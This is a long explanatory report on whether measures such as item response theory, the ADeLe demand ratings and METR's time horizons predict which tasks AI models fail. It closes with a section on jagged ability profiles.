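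Zeinfeld and colleagues checked for false alarms by replacing the chatbots with random groups of students and repeating the analysis 50 times. The regression flagged no items on the entrance exam and only a few on the chemistry test. This is good evidence that the method works for independent test-takers, but the check can't detect the problem with repeated runs, because the students in each group were different people.

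Pooling can also hide large differences between chatbots. A pass rate of 48% on item 6 might mean that every chatbot passes about half the time, or that three always pass and the other three always fail. In the second case, it would be misleading to describe the failures as a weakness of chatbots in general. The six chatbots' total scores did form two clusters, with the older versions below the newer ones.

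*Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses* (Strugatski and Alexandron, 2025), an earlier study by two members of the team, directly found differences between chatbots. The test-takers included 20 runs each of ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers counted how often each test-taker failed an easier item but passed a harder one. A student who answers three of five items correctly would ideally get the three easiest right, and every departure from this pattern adds to the count.

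All three chatbots had more of these reversals than students on both the chemistry test and the entrance exam. The chatbots also differed from each other on most of the measures. The p-values again count each run as a separate person, so they overstate the certainty. But the finding that chatbots often fail easy items and pass hard ones agrees with the chemistry pass rates.

A better design would treat each chatbot as one test-taker and use its repeated runs to estimate its chance of passing each item. With only six chatbots, researchers could describe those six, but they would need many different models to make claims about AI in general.

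### Do models fail the same items as each other?

If mostly the same items were hard for different models, one model's failures could predict another's, even where human results couldn't. The *RIDE* data suggest a good deal of overlap. When Li and colleagues hid a fifth of the 35 models' answers and predicted them with the Rasch formula, the AUROC was about 0.90.

Part of that success comes from knowing which models are strong, since their accuracy ranged from 13% to 95%. Using only each model's published accuracy would give an AUROC of about 0.79. The rise to 0.90 comes mainly from the questions' difficulties, so the order of difficulty must be largely the same across models. But all the questions are from one maths dataset, and the order may be less consistent on a more varied test.

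In their study of the four exams, Li and colleagues found that the models' difficulty ratings agreed more with each other than with the students' results. They call this a "machine consensus", but it doesn't establish that the models failed the same items.

The order of difficulty can change with a model's strength, as it did in the linguistics olympiad. The Iquito problem was the hardest for the ten best entries from small models, which had to run within 30 minutes on a single modest graphics card. None of these entries got an exact answer on either of the problem's two tasks. For the large models, Iquito was of middling difficulty, and the hardest problem was about colour words in Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea.

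The small entries did better at translating from Komnzo into English than at any other task, yet the strongest commercial models failed it under automatic scoring. Some of this reversal may be due to the scoring, which relies on matching text. The jury gave 16 points to Claude Opus 4.8 for the whole Komnzo problem, while the automatic method gave it 9.2. Researchers need to check that the failed answers were actually wrong before they treat such a reversal as a real difference in ability.

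## Do detailed demand rubrics predict AI failure better?

A chemistry question can require specialist knowledge, careful reading and a long calculation, but Bloom's taxonomy assigns it only one level. A newer method, ADeLe, rates the same question on each of 18 kinds of demand and also scores how hard the answer is to guess. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, gives the method's full name as "AI Evaluation with Demand Levels".

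The method comes from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation*, which Zhou and colleagues released as a preprint in March 2025 and published in *Nature* in April 2026. Its ratings are much better than Bloom's levels at predicting which items a model will fail. But for reasoning models on unfamiliar benchmarks, they are only slightly better than a single rating of overall difficulty.

### Eighteen scales and a guessing score

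| Group | What the scales cover |
|---|---|
| Cognitive (11) | attention and search; understanding language; expressing ideas; forming concepts and abstractions; picking out relevant information; monitoring one's own thinking; knowing what one doesn't know; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | natural sciences; social sciences and humanities; applied sciences; formal sciences such as mathematics; everyday knowledge |
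| Extraneous (2) | atypicality; volume |

Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high). In one classic puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the reader has to say where Sally will look for it. The puzzle might be rated level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Atypicality measures how unlikely an item, or one like it, is to have appeared on the internet or in textbooks and tests. "What is 2 + 2?" is level 0, while adding two very long numbers is level 3, because that exact sum has probably never appeared anywhere. A model can't rely on having memorised the answer to a highly atypical item.

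Volume depends on the logarithm of the time a fully competent person would need, and level 5 starts at about 16 hours. Ten easy additions have more volume than one, though each requires the same quantitative reasoning. If a model gets each addition right 95% of the time and needs all ten right to score, its chance of success is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

The guessing score, which Zhou and colleagues call unguessability, is the percentage chance that a guess is wrong. It is 75 for a question with four options and 100 for a good open question.

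OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 items on 18 scales, producing 289,944 ratings. For each rating, it received the item and a rubric describing each level of the scale with examples, then reasoned step by step before choosing a level. The items came from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, including law school admission tests, olympiad maths and chemistry problems.

The team removed about 27% of its initial 21,996 items, mostly because GPT-4o flagged them as flawed or two grading models gave conflicting verdicts on GPT-4o's answer. This removes noise, but people don't filter their own questions this way, so failures in everyday use are probably harder to predict.

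Fifteen models then attempted the items. Their success rates ranged from 10% for OpenAI's Babbage-002 to 84% for its reasoning model o1. The others included Meta's Llama 3 models and four small reasoning models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

### What a level is supposed to mean

The levels also have a definition in terms of people. At level l, a random group of 10^l people should have at least a 95% chance of including someone who answers correctly. If each person has a chance p of answering correctly, the chance that at least one of n people does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At level 3, n is 1,000, and setting this chance to 0.95 gives

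p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

So about 3 people in 1,000 should be able to answer a level 3 item. The preprint also gives a looser rule of thumb, based partly on education statistics, that roughly one person in 10^(l − 1) can solve an item at level l, which is 10 people in 1,000 at level 3.

| Level | Share of people who succeed, by the definition | Share by the rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 100% |
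| 2 | 3% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.003% | 0.01% |

In one example, the preprint places a ten-option question at level 1 because one person in ten would guess the answer, but under both rules a success rate of one in ten means level 2.

Nobody appears to have checked these percentages on human test-takers, and some look far too low. In one item, a picture 4 cm wide and 6 cm long is enlarged until it is 10 cm wide, and the test-taker has to find the new length. GPT-4o and the human raters both put the item's highest demand, knowledge of formal sciences, at level 2. By definition, only about 3% of people could meet that demand, but surely many more can work out that the answer is 15 cm. The battery includes questions from the SAT and other human exams, so researchers could compare the levels with people's actual results.

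Predictions about AI can work even if the percentages are wrong, as long as the levels put items in a useful order. Wrong percentages matter more for the claim that all 18 scales use the same unit. If level 4 in logic and level 4 in social knowledge don't correspond to the same share of people, there is little reason to treat them as equally demanding.

### From a curve to an ability

Zhou and colleagues measure a model's ability on each scale by how its success rate changes as the level of demand rises. At each level, they use only items that have no higher demand on any other scale. When measuring chemistry knowledge, for example, they would exclude an item that requires level 3 chemistry knowledge and level 5 maths, because a model may fail it on the maths.

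They then fit a falling S-shaped curve to the success rates. A model's ability is roughly the demand level at which its curve crosses 50%. Item response theory uses the same form of curve, but here the difficulty comes from the ratings, so the team can estimate one model's ability without results from any others.

For natural-science knowledge, 3,785 items met the condition. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B solved 62% of them and had an ability of 4.3. If the curve had a slope of 1, that ability would mean a 79% chance of success at level 3 and 33% at level 5.

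Ability estimated this way depends less on the mix of items than average accuracy does. If the team repeated the 699 level 5 items 500 times, Llama's accuracy would fall from 62% to below 40%. But the success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would the estimated ability.

For strong models, however, the estimate depends heavily on an assumption. The team adds a level 20, where it assumes every model scores zero, and gives this point half of the total weight when fitting the curve. A model that still solves most items at level 5 gets an ability above 5 by extrapolation, because the battery has no separate, harder levels to test it on.

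A model's abilities on all the scales form a profile, which researchers can compare with an item's demands. In the preprint's example, which uses four scales, a model has abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) and an item has demands of (0, 4, 1, 0). Subtracting the demands from the abilities gives 1, −2, 3 and 2. The model exceeds the demands on three scales but falls two levels short on the second, so it is predicted to fail because of its second ability.

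This assumes that strength on one scale can't make up for weakness on another. In the *Nature* supplement, Zhou and colleagues test a formula in which it partly can. They use the Rasch formula to turn each difference into a chance of success, then average these chances with the guessing score. Without the guessing score, the four chances in the example are 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. Their ordinary average is 67% and their geometric mean is 52%. The type of average that worked best in the team's tests gives 57%.

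So averaging this way wouldn't predict failure in the preprint's example. It still ranks real items fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.76, but its calibration error is about 11 percentage points.

### Forecasts for new items

To improve predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained assessors, separate models that predict whether an AI system will succeed on an item. Their main assessor is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about an item's ratings. They trained it on one AI model's past results and did not give it the text of the items.

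They compared it with two assessors that do use the text. One is a random forest that takes the average of the item's word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The other is a small Llama model that they fine-tuned to predict success from the full question.

The team tested each assessor on new items from tasks seen in training, on whole tasks withheld from training, and on whole benchmarks withheld from training. The table shows average AUROCs, weighted toward more accurate AI models. It also includes tests from the *Nature* supplement in which a random forest received only the Bloom level GPT-4o assigned to each item, or only GPT-4o's rating of the item's overall difficulty from 1 to 5.

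| Information used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 demand ratings and guessing score | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Full text (fine-tuned Llama) | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Average word embedding | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Overall difficulty rating | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Bloom level | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Bloom level and difficulty rating | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

The supplement's captions seem to swap the new-task and new-benchmark results for the last three rows, because each caption gives the main assessor's score from the other test. The table corrects this.

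On familiar tasks, the demand ratings predict failure as well as the fine-tuned Llama and need far less training time. Once GPT-4o has rated the items, the random forest trains in about four seconds on a laptop, while Llama takes 300 hours on a graphics processor. The ratings have a clearer advantage on new benchmarks, where their calibration error is also much lower, at about 4 percentage points compared with 12 for Llama.

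Assessors that use word embeddings do slightly worse than guessing on new benchmarks. This can happen if an assessor mostly learns average success rates. Withholding an easy benchmark lowers the average in the remaining data, so the assessor underestimates success on the easy items. Withholding a hard benchmark has the opposite effect.

Bloom's levels are the weakest predictor on familiar and new tasks, and on new benchmarks they beat only the word embeddings. For o1 on new benchmarks, their AUROC is 0.50, the same as guessing. GPT-4o's rating of an item's difficulty predicts better in all three tests. Adding Bloom's levels to that rating improves prediction somewhat on familiar and new tasks, but barely on new benchmarks (from 0.70 to 0.71). This is the expected pattern if part of what Bloom's levels capture is specific to the benchmarks in the training data.

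An AUROC calculated across many benchmarks can exaggerate how well an assessor separates individual items. If a model solves 90% of the items on one benchmark and 30% on another of the same size, an assessor that uses only the benchmark's identity would have an AUROC of 0.81, though it couldn't separate items within either benchmark. On familiar tasks, a model's average on each task would therefore be a tougher baseline than the overall average that Zhou and colleagues mention. The new-benchmark test is less open to this objection because the assessor has no past results from the benchmark, but its AUROC could still benefit from predicting that a whole benchmark is hard.

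### Which ratings do the work?

Zhou and colleagues also trained assessors on only some of the ratings.

| Information used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 ratings and guessing score | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The 16 cognitive and knowledge ratings | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Five ratings and guessing score | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Atypicality, volume and guessing score | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

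The last row covers how familiar the item is, how long it takes and how easy it is to guess. These plain features, which a taxonomy has to improve on, predict a good deal of failure by themselves. Adding the cognitive and knowledge ratings raises the AUROC by about 0.10 in all three tests, so demands defined in human terms improve prediction beyond the plain features. The earlier studies of Bloom's levels didn't test whether those levels do the same.

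Removing atypicality, volume and the guessing score lowers predictive performance by only 0.01 to 0.02. These three could still have a substantial effect on failure, because many of the ratings rise and fall together and the remaining ones can carry some of the same information. GPT-4o rated multiple-choice items with the answer options visible, which may have influenced its cognitive ratings.

The ratings overlap, which makes it hard to say which kind of thinking causes a failure. For example, the abstraction rating correlates above 0.8 with two of the others. The most useful rating overall is for knowing what one doesn't know, but it's unclear how a rater can judge this from a question alone. GPT-4o, the rater, may partly be estimating how likely someone is to get the question wrong, which would make this rating another measure of general difficulty.

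An assessor that uses only five ratings and the guessing score predicts failures on new benchmarks almost as well as the full assessor. The team chose these features by how much they had helped the full assessors on the same data, so the result may slightly overstate how well the smaller set works. The most useful features also vary between model families. Logical reasoning is the second most useful feature for predicting the Llama models' failures, but it isn't among the top ten for the small DeepSeek models.

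A random forest could predict failures accurately even if a model did better at level 4 than at level 3, so its accuracy doesn't prove that models fail more often as human-defined demands rise. More direct evidence comes from items on which no other demand is higher than the one being tested. Among these items, success falls as the level rises for 17 of the 18 scales, with correlations stronger than 0.25 for 14 of them. The exception is spatial reasoning, for which the battery has few suitable items.

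### Why one model can pass and fail "reasoning" tests

Demand ratings may also explain results that seem to contradict each other. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output gets nearly everything right on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. On OlymMATH, which has olympiad-style problems, it scores 61.8% on the easy half and 13.3% on the hard half. Researchers could cite GSM8K as proof that the model can reason, or OlymMATH as proof that it can't.

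Zhou and colleagues rated GSM8K as making low demands on logical and quantitative reasoning. Most items in the easy half of OlymMATH are at level 3 on these scales, while the hard half has far more items at level 4. They argue that the model's ability lies around these levels, where its success rate falls fastest, so a small rise in demand causes a large drop in success. A much stronger or much weaker model would show a smaller gap between the two halves.

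Their explanation of another result is more open to dispute. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a widely discussed 2025 paper, tested reasoning models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. The models' success collapsed once the puzzles had enough pieces, and this was presented as evidence that the models can't really reason. Zhou and colleagues found that larger puzzles had higher volume, while the reasoning demands stayed around levels 2 to 4. They conclude that the models failed mainly because the puzzles were longer.

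A critic could reply that carrying out a long plan without errors is part of reasoning. The ratings can't settle this, because the rubrics already count length as a separate demand. A better test would be to edit the puzzles to change one demand at a time, as Cui and colleagues did with maths problems.

### How reliable are language models as raters?

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five members of the team rated 50 items on each scale, with three people rating each item. When their ratings differed by two or more levels, they discussed the item until they agreed. Zhou and colleagues report an average agreement of 0.83 among the human raters before discussion, and 0.86 between GPT-4o and the agreed ratings.

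These figures sound better than they are. The measure, r_WG, compares the variance in the ratings with what random ratings would produce:

r_WG = 1 − (observed variance / variance of random ratings)

Random ratings on six levels have a variance of about 2.92. Two ratings that differ by one level have a variance of 0.5 by the usual formula, so two raters who differed by exactly one level on every item would still score 0.83. GPT-4o could score 0.86 even if it were one level off on about four items in five. By the paper's definition, one level is roughly a tenfold difference in how many people can succeed.

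The human raters also wrote the paper, so people outside the project might agree less. Some of GPT-4o's ratings are clearly odd. For a biology question on the results of fertilisation, it rated the demand for applied-science knowledge at level 4, while the human raters agreed on level 0.

The predictions don't depend much on which model does the rating. With ratings from DeepSeek-V3, the AUROCs are 0.84, 0.81 and 0.74 in the three tests, almost the same as with GPT-4o's. With ratings from a small Llama model, which agreed less with the human raters, the AUROCs fall to 0.80, 0.76 and 0.71. GPT-4o is the most predictable of the 15 models under all three raters, so its predictability isn't just because it rated its own test.

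Newer raters could introduce a different error by giving items levels that are too low because they find most of them easy. In the team's check, GPT-4o sometimes rated an item's highest demand two or more levels above the human consensus, but never that far below it. None of the three raters is newer than DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, so this check doesn't rule out the problem in today's models. In the study of four exams described earlier, GPT-5 was worse than the older GPT-4.1 at estimating which questions students find hard.

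A new rater that gave systematically lower demand levels would also distort comparisons over time. A model whose ability was estimated from GPT-4o's ratings would seem more likely to succeed on items the new rater had labelled. Researchers could detect this by having both raters label the same items.

### Weaker results for reasoning models

AUROC on new benchmarks averages 0.75 but varies widely between models. The table compares two models that weren't trained to reason at length (the first two rows) with three that were.

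| Model | Demand ratings, familiar tasks | Demand ratings, new benchmarks | Fine-tuned Llama, new benchmarks | Difficulty rating, new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| o1-mini | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| o1 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

On new benchmarks, the demand ratings beat a single difficulty rating by about 0.10 for GPT-4o. Across all six reasoning models in the study, the average gap is only about 0.015. The leading models of 2026 also reason at length before answering, so the smaller gap probably better indicates how well this version of the method would work for them.

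The main problem is that the link between demands and failure changes from one benchmark to another. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the battery has too few very hard items to challenge strong models, which still solve many items at level 5. That can't fully explain the results, because the same items give an AUROC of 0.85 for o1 on familiar tasks, almost as high as for GPT-4o. They also suggest that the 20 benchmarks cover too few combinations of demands, which fits the changing link better but doesn't explain why prediction worsens more for reasoning models than for others.

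None of the method's 18 ratings covers tasks beyond text, such as reading an image, which seemed to cause chatbots trouble on the chemistry test described earlier. The team also left out tasks with long answers or several valid ones, because such answers are hard to grade automatically. That excludes most of the creative work at the top of Bloom's taxonomy.

The battery also doesn't test agents, which carry out tasks over many steps using tools or other software. *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a review by one of the paper's secondary authors, gives the example of systems that handle advanced maths but struggle to play Pokémon well. The battery consists of separate questions with fixed answers, so it can't show whether the ratings would predict failures in a long game, where one bad move can affect everything that follows.

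Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric for harder items that would divide the present 5+ category into levels from 5 to 10+. Under the population-based definition, finding one person who could solve a level 10 item might take a random group of 10 billion people, more than the world's population. Nobody could check such a level by testing people, so it would have to rest on raters' judgement or AI systems' results.

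## Does the time a task takes people predict AI failure?

Unlike rating a task on 18 scales of demand, timing people on it doesn't require a theory of what kinds of thinking there are. Time can also be measured for long jobs such as debugging a program, which ADeLe's questions leave out.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, based its best-known measure on how long tasks take people. Across its software tasks, which range from seconds to many hours, this time predicts AI success well. It predicts success much less accurately among tasks of similar length and in some other fields.

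### METR's time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take on tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's current method uses 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task comes with instructions and a program that scores the result.

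METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks under much the same conditions as the AI agents. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these professionals have about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4), or two hours.

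The formula, which METR (2026) sets out in a research note from March, can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's human time, h is the model's 50% horizon, and the slope β controls how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The fitted h and β are the values that make the model's results most likely. Each task in a family of n similar tasks has a weight of 1/√n, so a family of 16 counts as four tasks.

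Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and a slope of 1. On a 30-minute task, t/h is 0.25 and the chance of success is 1/1.25, or 80%, so the model's 80% horizon is 30 minutes. On an eight-hour task, t/h is 4 and the chance of success is 1/5, or 20%. With a slope of 0.5, success falls more gradually as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon is only 7.5 minutes.

This is an item response formula that uses the logarithm of human time as the item's difficulty. Unlike a difficulty estimated from the AI results, human time is obtained independently of them, so it could fail to predict them.

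GPT-4, from 2023, has a horizon of about four minutes. METR estimates a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the Opus 4.6 estimate. The interval is wide because the suite has few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable on that suite. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), adds longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

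### How well length predicts success

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI and let its relationship with human time curve to fit the data. They call time's predictive power strong overall, judging it against a reference line on which time explains half the variation in difficulty (a correlation of about 0.71).

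Human difficulty correlated much less strongly with model difficulty on the four exams described earlier, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.39. But METR's longest tasks take people tens of thousands of times as long as its shortest, and a wide range makes a strong correlation more likely. If time explains half the variation across the whole suite, a test with a third of the spread in log time and the same unexplained variation would have a correlation of only about 0.32.

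The time a task takes people barely predicts AI failure between 2 and 30 minutes, because tasks in that range are all about equally difficult for AI. As a result, a model can raise its time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. When Nguyen and Fithian allowed for this, their predictions for unseen task families improved on all 12 measures.

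Models can also get very different results on tasks of similar length. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on every task, six runs would all have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks. Something other than length must decide most of these outcomes.

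Across the suite, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures. They would have expected about 60% if human time alone determined the chance of success and each run were independent.

### Whose time, and how well measured?

Errors in measuring task length may account for some of the variation in AI success that length fails to explain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, so a two-hour task could be recorded as taking 40 minutes or 6 hours. With a two-hour horizon and a slope of 1, the predicted chance of success would be 75% for a recorded time of 40 minutes and 25% for 6 hours.

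Averaging several attempts at a task reduces this error, but many tasks have too few attempts to average. METR used expert estimates for 29% of the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

METR also leaves failed human attempts out of its average task times, even though people who gave up would probably have needed longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises time horizons by 28% to 47%.

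An error that changes every task's estimated time by the same factor does little harm to predictions. If people needed twice as long as estimated for everything, every horizon would double, but the formula would give each model the same chance on each task. Uneven errors are worse because they distort how tasks compare. If METR's strongest professionals tended to attempt the hardest tasks, for example, those tasks would look too short compared with the rest. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

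The time a task takes also depends on how well the person knows the project. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer without that knowledge. A bug that takes a newcomer three hours might take an experienced employee 20 minutes. The newcomer's time seems the fairer measure for an AI agent that also starts without context, but a company that looks up its own employees' times on METR's curve will overestimate how often the agent succeeds.

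Failures on very short tasks can also distort the estimates. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better. Without the failures on short tasks, the fitted curve could start higher and fall more steeply, which almost doubled the 80% horizon to over two hours.

### A constant chance of failure

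Longer tasks may be harder simply because they give a model more chances to make a fatal mistake. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple version of this idea in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose that a model has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time. If it has a 50% chance of getting through two hours of work, it has a 50% chance of getting through the next two, and so a 25% chance on a four-hour task. The formula is

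P(success) = (1/2)^(t/h)

The 50% horizon, h, works like a radioactive half-life. The table compares this curve with METR's formula for a model with a two-hour horizon.

| Human time | Constant failure rate | METR's formula, slope 1 | METR's formula, slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% | 89% | 78% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 67% | 60% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 25% | 33% | 40% |
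| 8 hours | 6% | 20% | 30% |

If the failure rate is constant, as in Ord's model, the 80% horizon is about 0.32 times the 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over one hour and a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a ratio of about 0.1. That ratio corresponds to a slope of about 0.6 in METR's formula, much shallower than Ord's model predicts.

That ratio depends on the type of curve, though. METR tried several other curves for recent models, and these lowered 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full to Opus 4.6, its ratio would be about 0.3, close to Ord's value, but the two changes may not come from the same curve.

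METR also tried a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to rise or fall during a task. The curve predicted results on unseen task families about as well as METR's usual formula. A constant rate is one special case of the curve, so this result doesn't show that the rate is constant.

The failure rate can also appear to drop during long tasks even when it is constant for each kind of task. Suppose a model has a half-life of 30 minutes on half the tasks and 8 hours on the other half. It succeeds on 45% of two-hour tasks overall. If its failure rate were the same constant on all tasks, we would expect it to succeed on 4% of eight-hour tasks. It actually succeeds on 25%, nearly all of them tasks with the 8-hour half-life.

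Even a perfect fit wouldn't show that models fail through random slips. Suppose each hour of work has a 29% chance of including a step that the model can never do. The success rate would still halve with every two hours of task length, but repeated runs of a task would always end the same way, whereas random slips would make them vary. GPT-5 got consistent results on two-thirds of the tasks around its horizon, which suggests that missing abilities matter more there than random slips. If so, length predicts failure partly because a longer task is more likely to contain something the model can't do.

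### Messier tasks and other fields

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear success criteria that can be checked automatically. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when their work was judged as a whole instead of checked automatically.

In other fields, METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons, but the horizons differed in length. It expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. If human time predicted success well within each field, researchers could handle this variation by measuring a separate horizon for each one.

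In some fields, the time a task takes people is a poor predictor of AI failure. When METR extended its analysis to video understanding, it found a low correlation between human time and AI success. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that human time had little predictive power across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Ord's paper notes that some simple spatial tasks are quick for people but hard for AI, while AI can quickly do other tasks that would take people an extremely long time.

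In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI tested agents on its own employees' work. The agents completed 46% of research tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Success rates ranged by kind of work from 79% on checking training runs to 25% on complex coding for inference, the process of running a trained model. With a slope of 1, where doubling a task's length halves the odds of success, length alone could explain this gap only if the coding tasks took people about 11 times as long as the checks.

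Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. At 80% success, Naam's METR-based estimates are 33 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times the horizon inside Google. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam reconstructed the METR horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Real workloads may also include tasks nobody could complete, which would lower success at every task length.

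Even if Naam is right about the size of the gap, task length may still be a useful predictor inside these companies. Naam's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI. If the same agents complete 46% of three-hour tasks, the slope is about 0.6, the same as for Opus 4.6 on METR's suite. Success would then fall with length at a similar rate, but from a much lower starting point. The comparison is rough because the 12-minute and 46% figures may describe different agents.

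### Expert judgement in place of timing

Timing skilled people is expensive, so it would help if experts could judge a task's length or difficulty by reading it. METR compared experts' estimates with measured times and found that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. The average of two independent estimates would have slightly lower error variance than one timed attempt.

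Experts who rate a task's difficulty are judging something less concrete than how long it takes. In the *RIDE* project, expert ratings of competition maths problems correlated at only 0.34 with the problems' difficulty for models. Coarse tiers can still separate groups of problems well, as the easy and hard halves of OlymMATH did for one small reasoning model. But tiers have no common unit, so the step from "easy" to "hard" on one benchmark can't be compared with the same step on another. An hour is the same unit on every benchmark, although its meaning for AI varies.

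*BRIDGE* (2026) describes another way to avoid timing people on every new benchmark. It estimates each task's difficulty from AI results, matches these estimates to known human times, and uses the relationship to predict how long new tasks would take people. These predicted times can't serve as evidence that human time predicts AI failure, because they are calculated from AI results.

### Does the kind of thinking add to time?

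Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that it does, at least for short questions. Their cognitive and knowledge ratings improved predictions that already accounted for volume, the scale based on how long an item takes.

For longer work, the most relevant evidence comes from the judgement tasks in METR's November update. Models had to design new AI evaluations, which Bloom's taxonomy would class as "create", and score philosophical arguments, which it would class as "evaluate". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have improved at designing evaluations, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar".

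These results fit the idea that the top of Bloom's taxonomy is especially hard for AI, but differences in training could also explain them. Developers have improved coding and maths through reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answer. A computer can't check a new evaluation or a philosophical judgement that way, so these tasks are harder to train on, which may be why models do badly on them. Checking a formal proof also counts as "evaluate" in the taxonomy, but a computer can verify the result.

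The kind of task can also matter a lot. Opus 4.6's horizon falls from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR leaves out the public tasks. METR attributes most of the difference to a group of machine-learning optimisation tasks, at which this model is particularly good. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on any of the public tasks. Bloom's taxonomy has no level for optimisation, so it probably wouldn't predict this strength.

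Researchers could test the taxonomy directly by grading METR's tasks and adding the grade to its formula:

log odds of success = β(log h − log t) − γq

Here q is 1 for tasks at a chosen level, such as "evaluate", and 0 for the rest. If γ is close to zero, knowing the level adds little to the prediction from time alone. With a slope of 1, a γ of 0.7 would mean that an "evaluate" task is as hard for the model as a task at another level that takes people twice as long. The comparison would need to include tasks with automatically checkable answers at every level. Otherwise γ could measure the effect of checkability instead of the kind of thinking.

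## How uneven are AI ability profiles compared with human ones?

Researchers call an AI system's profile jagged when its strengths and weaknesses don't match what humans find easy and hard. For example, GPT-5 always passed some of the METR tasks that take humans about two hours and always failed others.

Most published comparisons find that AI systems have uneven ability profiles. But some of the best-known gaps have closed within months, and researchers built some of the tests from tasks AI systems were already known to fail. Human profiles are also uneven.

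### From Moravec's paradox to the jagged frontier

The robotics researcher Hans Moravec described an early version of the idea in *Mind Children* (1988). Computers could already play draughts and answer intelligence-test questions, but nobody could give them a one-year-old's skill at seeing and moving around. Moravec argued that because animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, people do both without effort and underrate how hard they are. Abstract reasoning, in his view, is recent and feels hard even when it takes little computation. This became known as Moravec's paradox.

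The term "jagged" came into use with language models. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, Mollick and colleagues gave GPT-4 to management consultants. It helped them on many tasks, but on one task chosen to be beyond its abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those who didn't. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, popularised the term "jagged intelligence" to describe models that could solve hard maths problems yet wrongly answer that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9.

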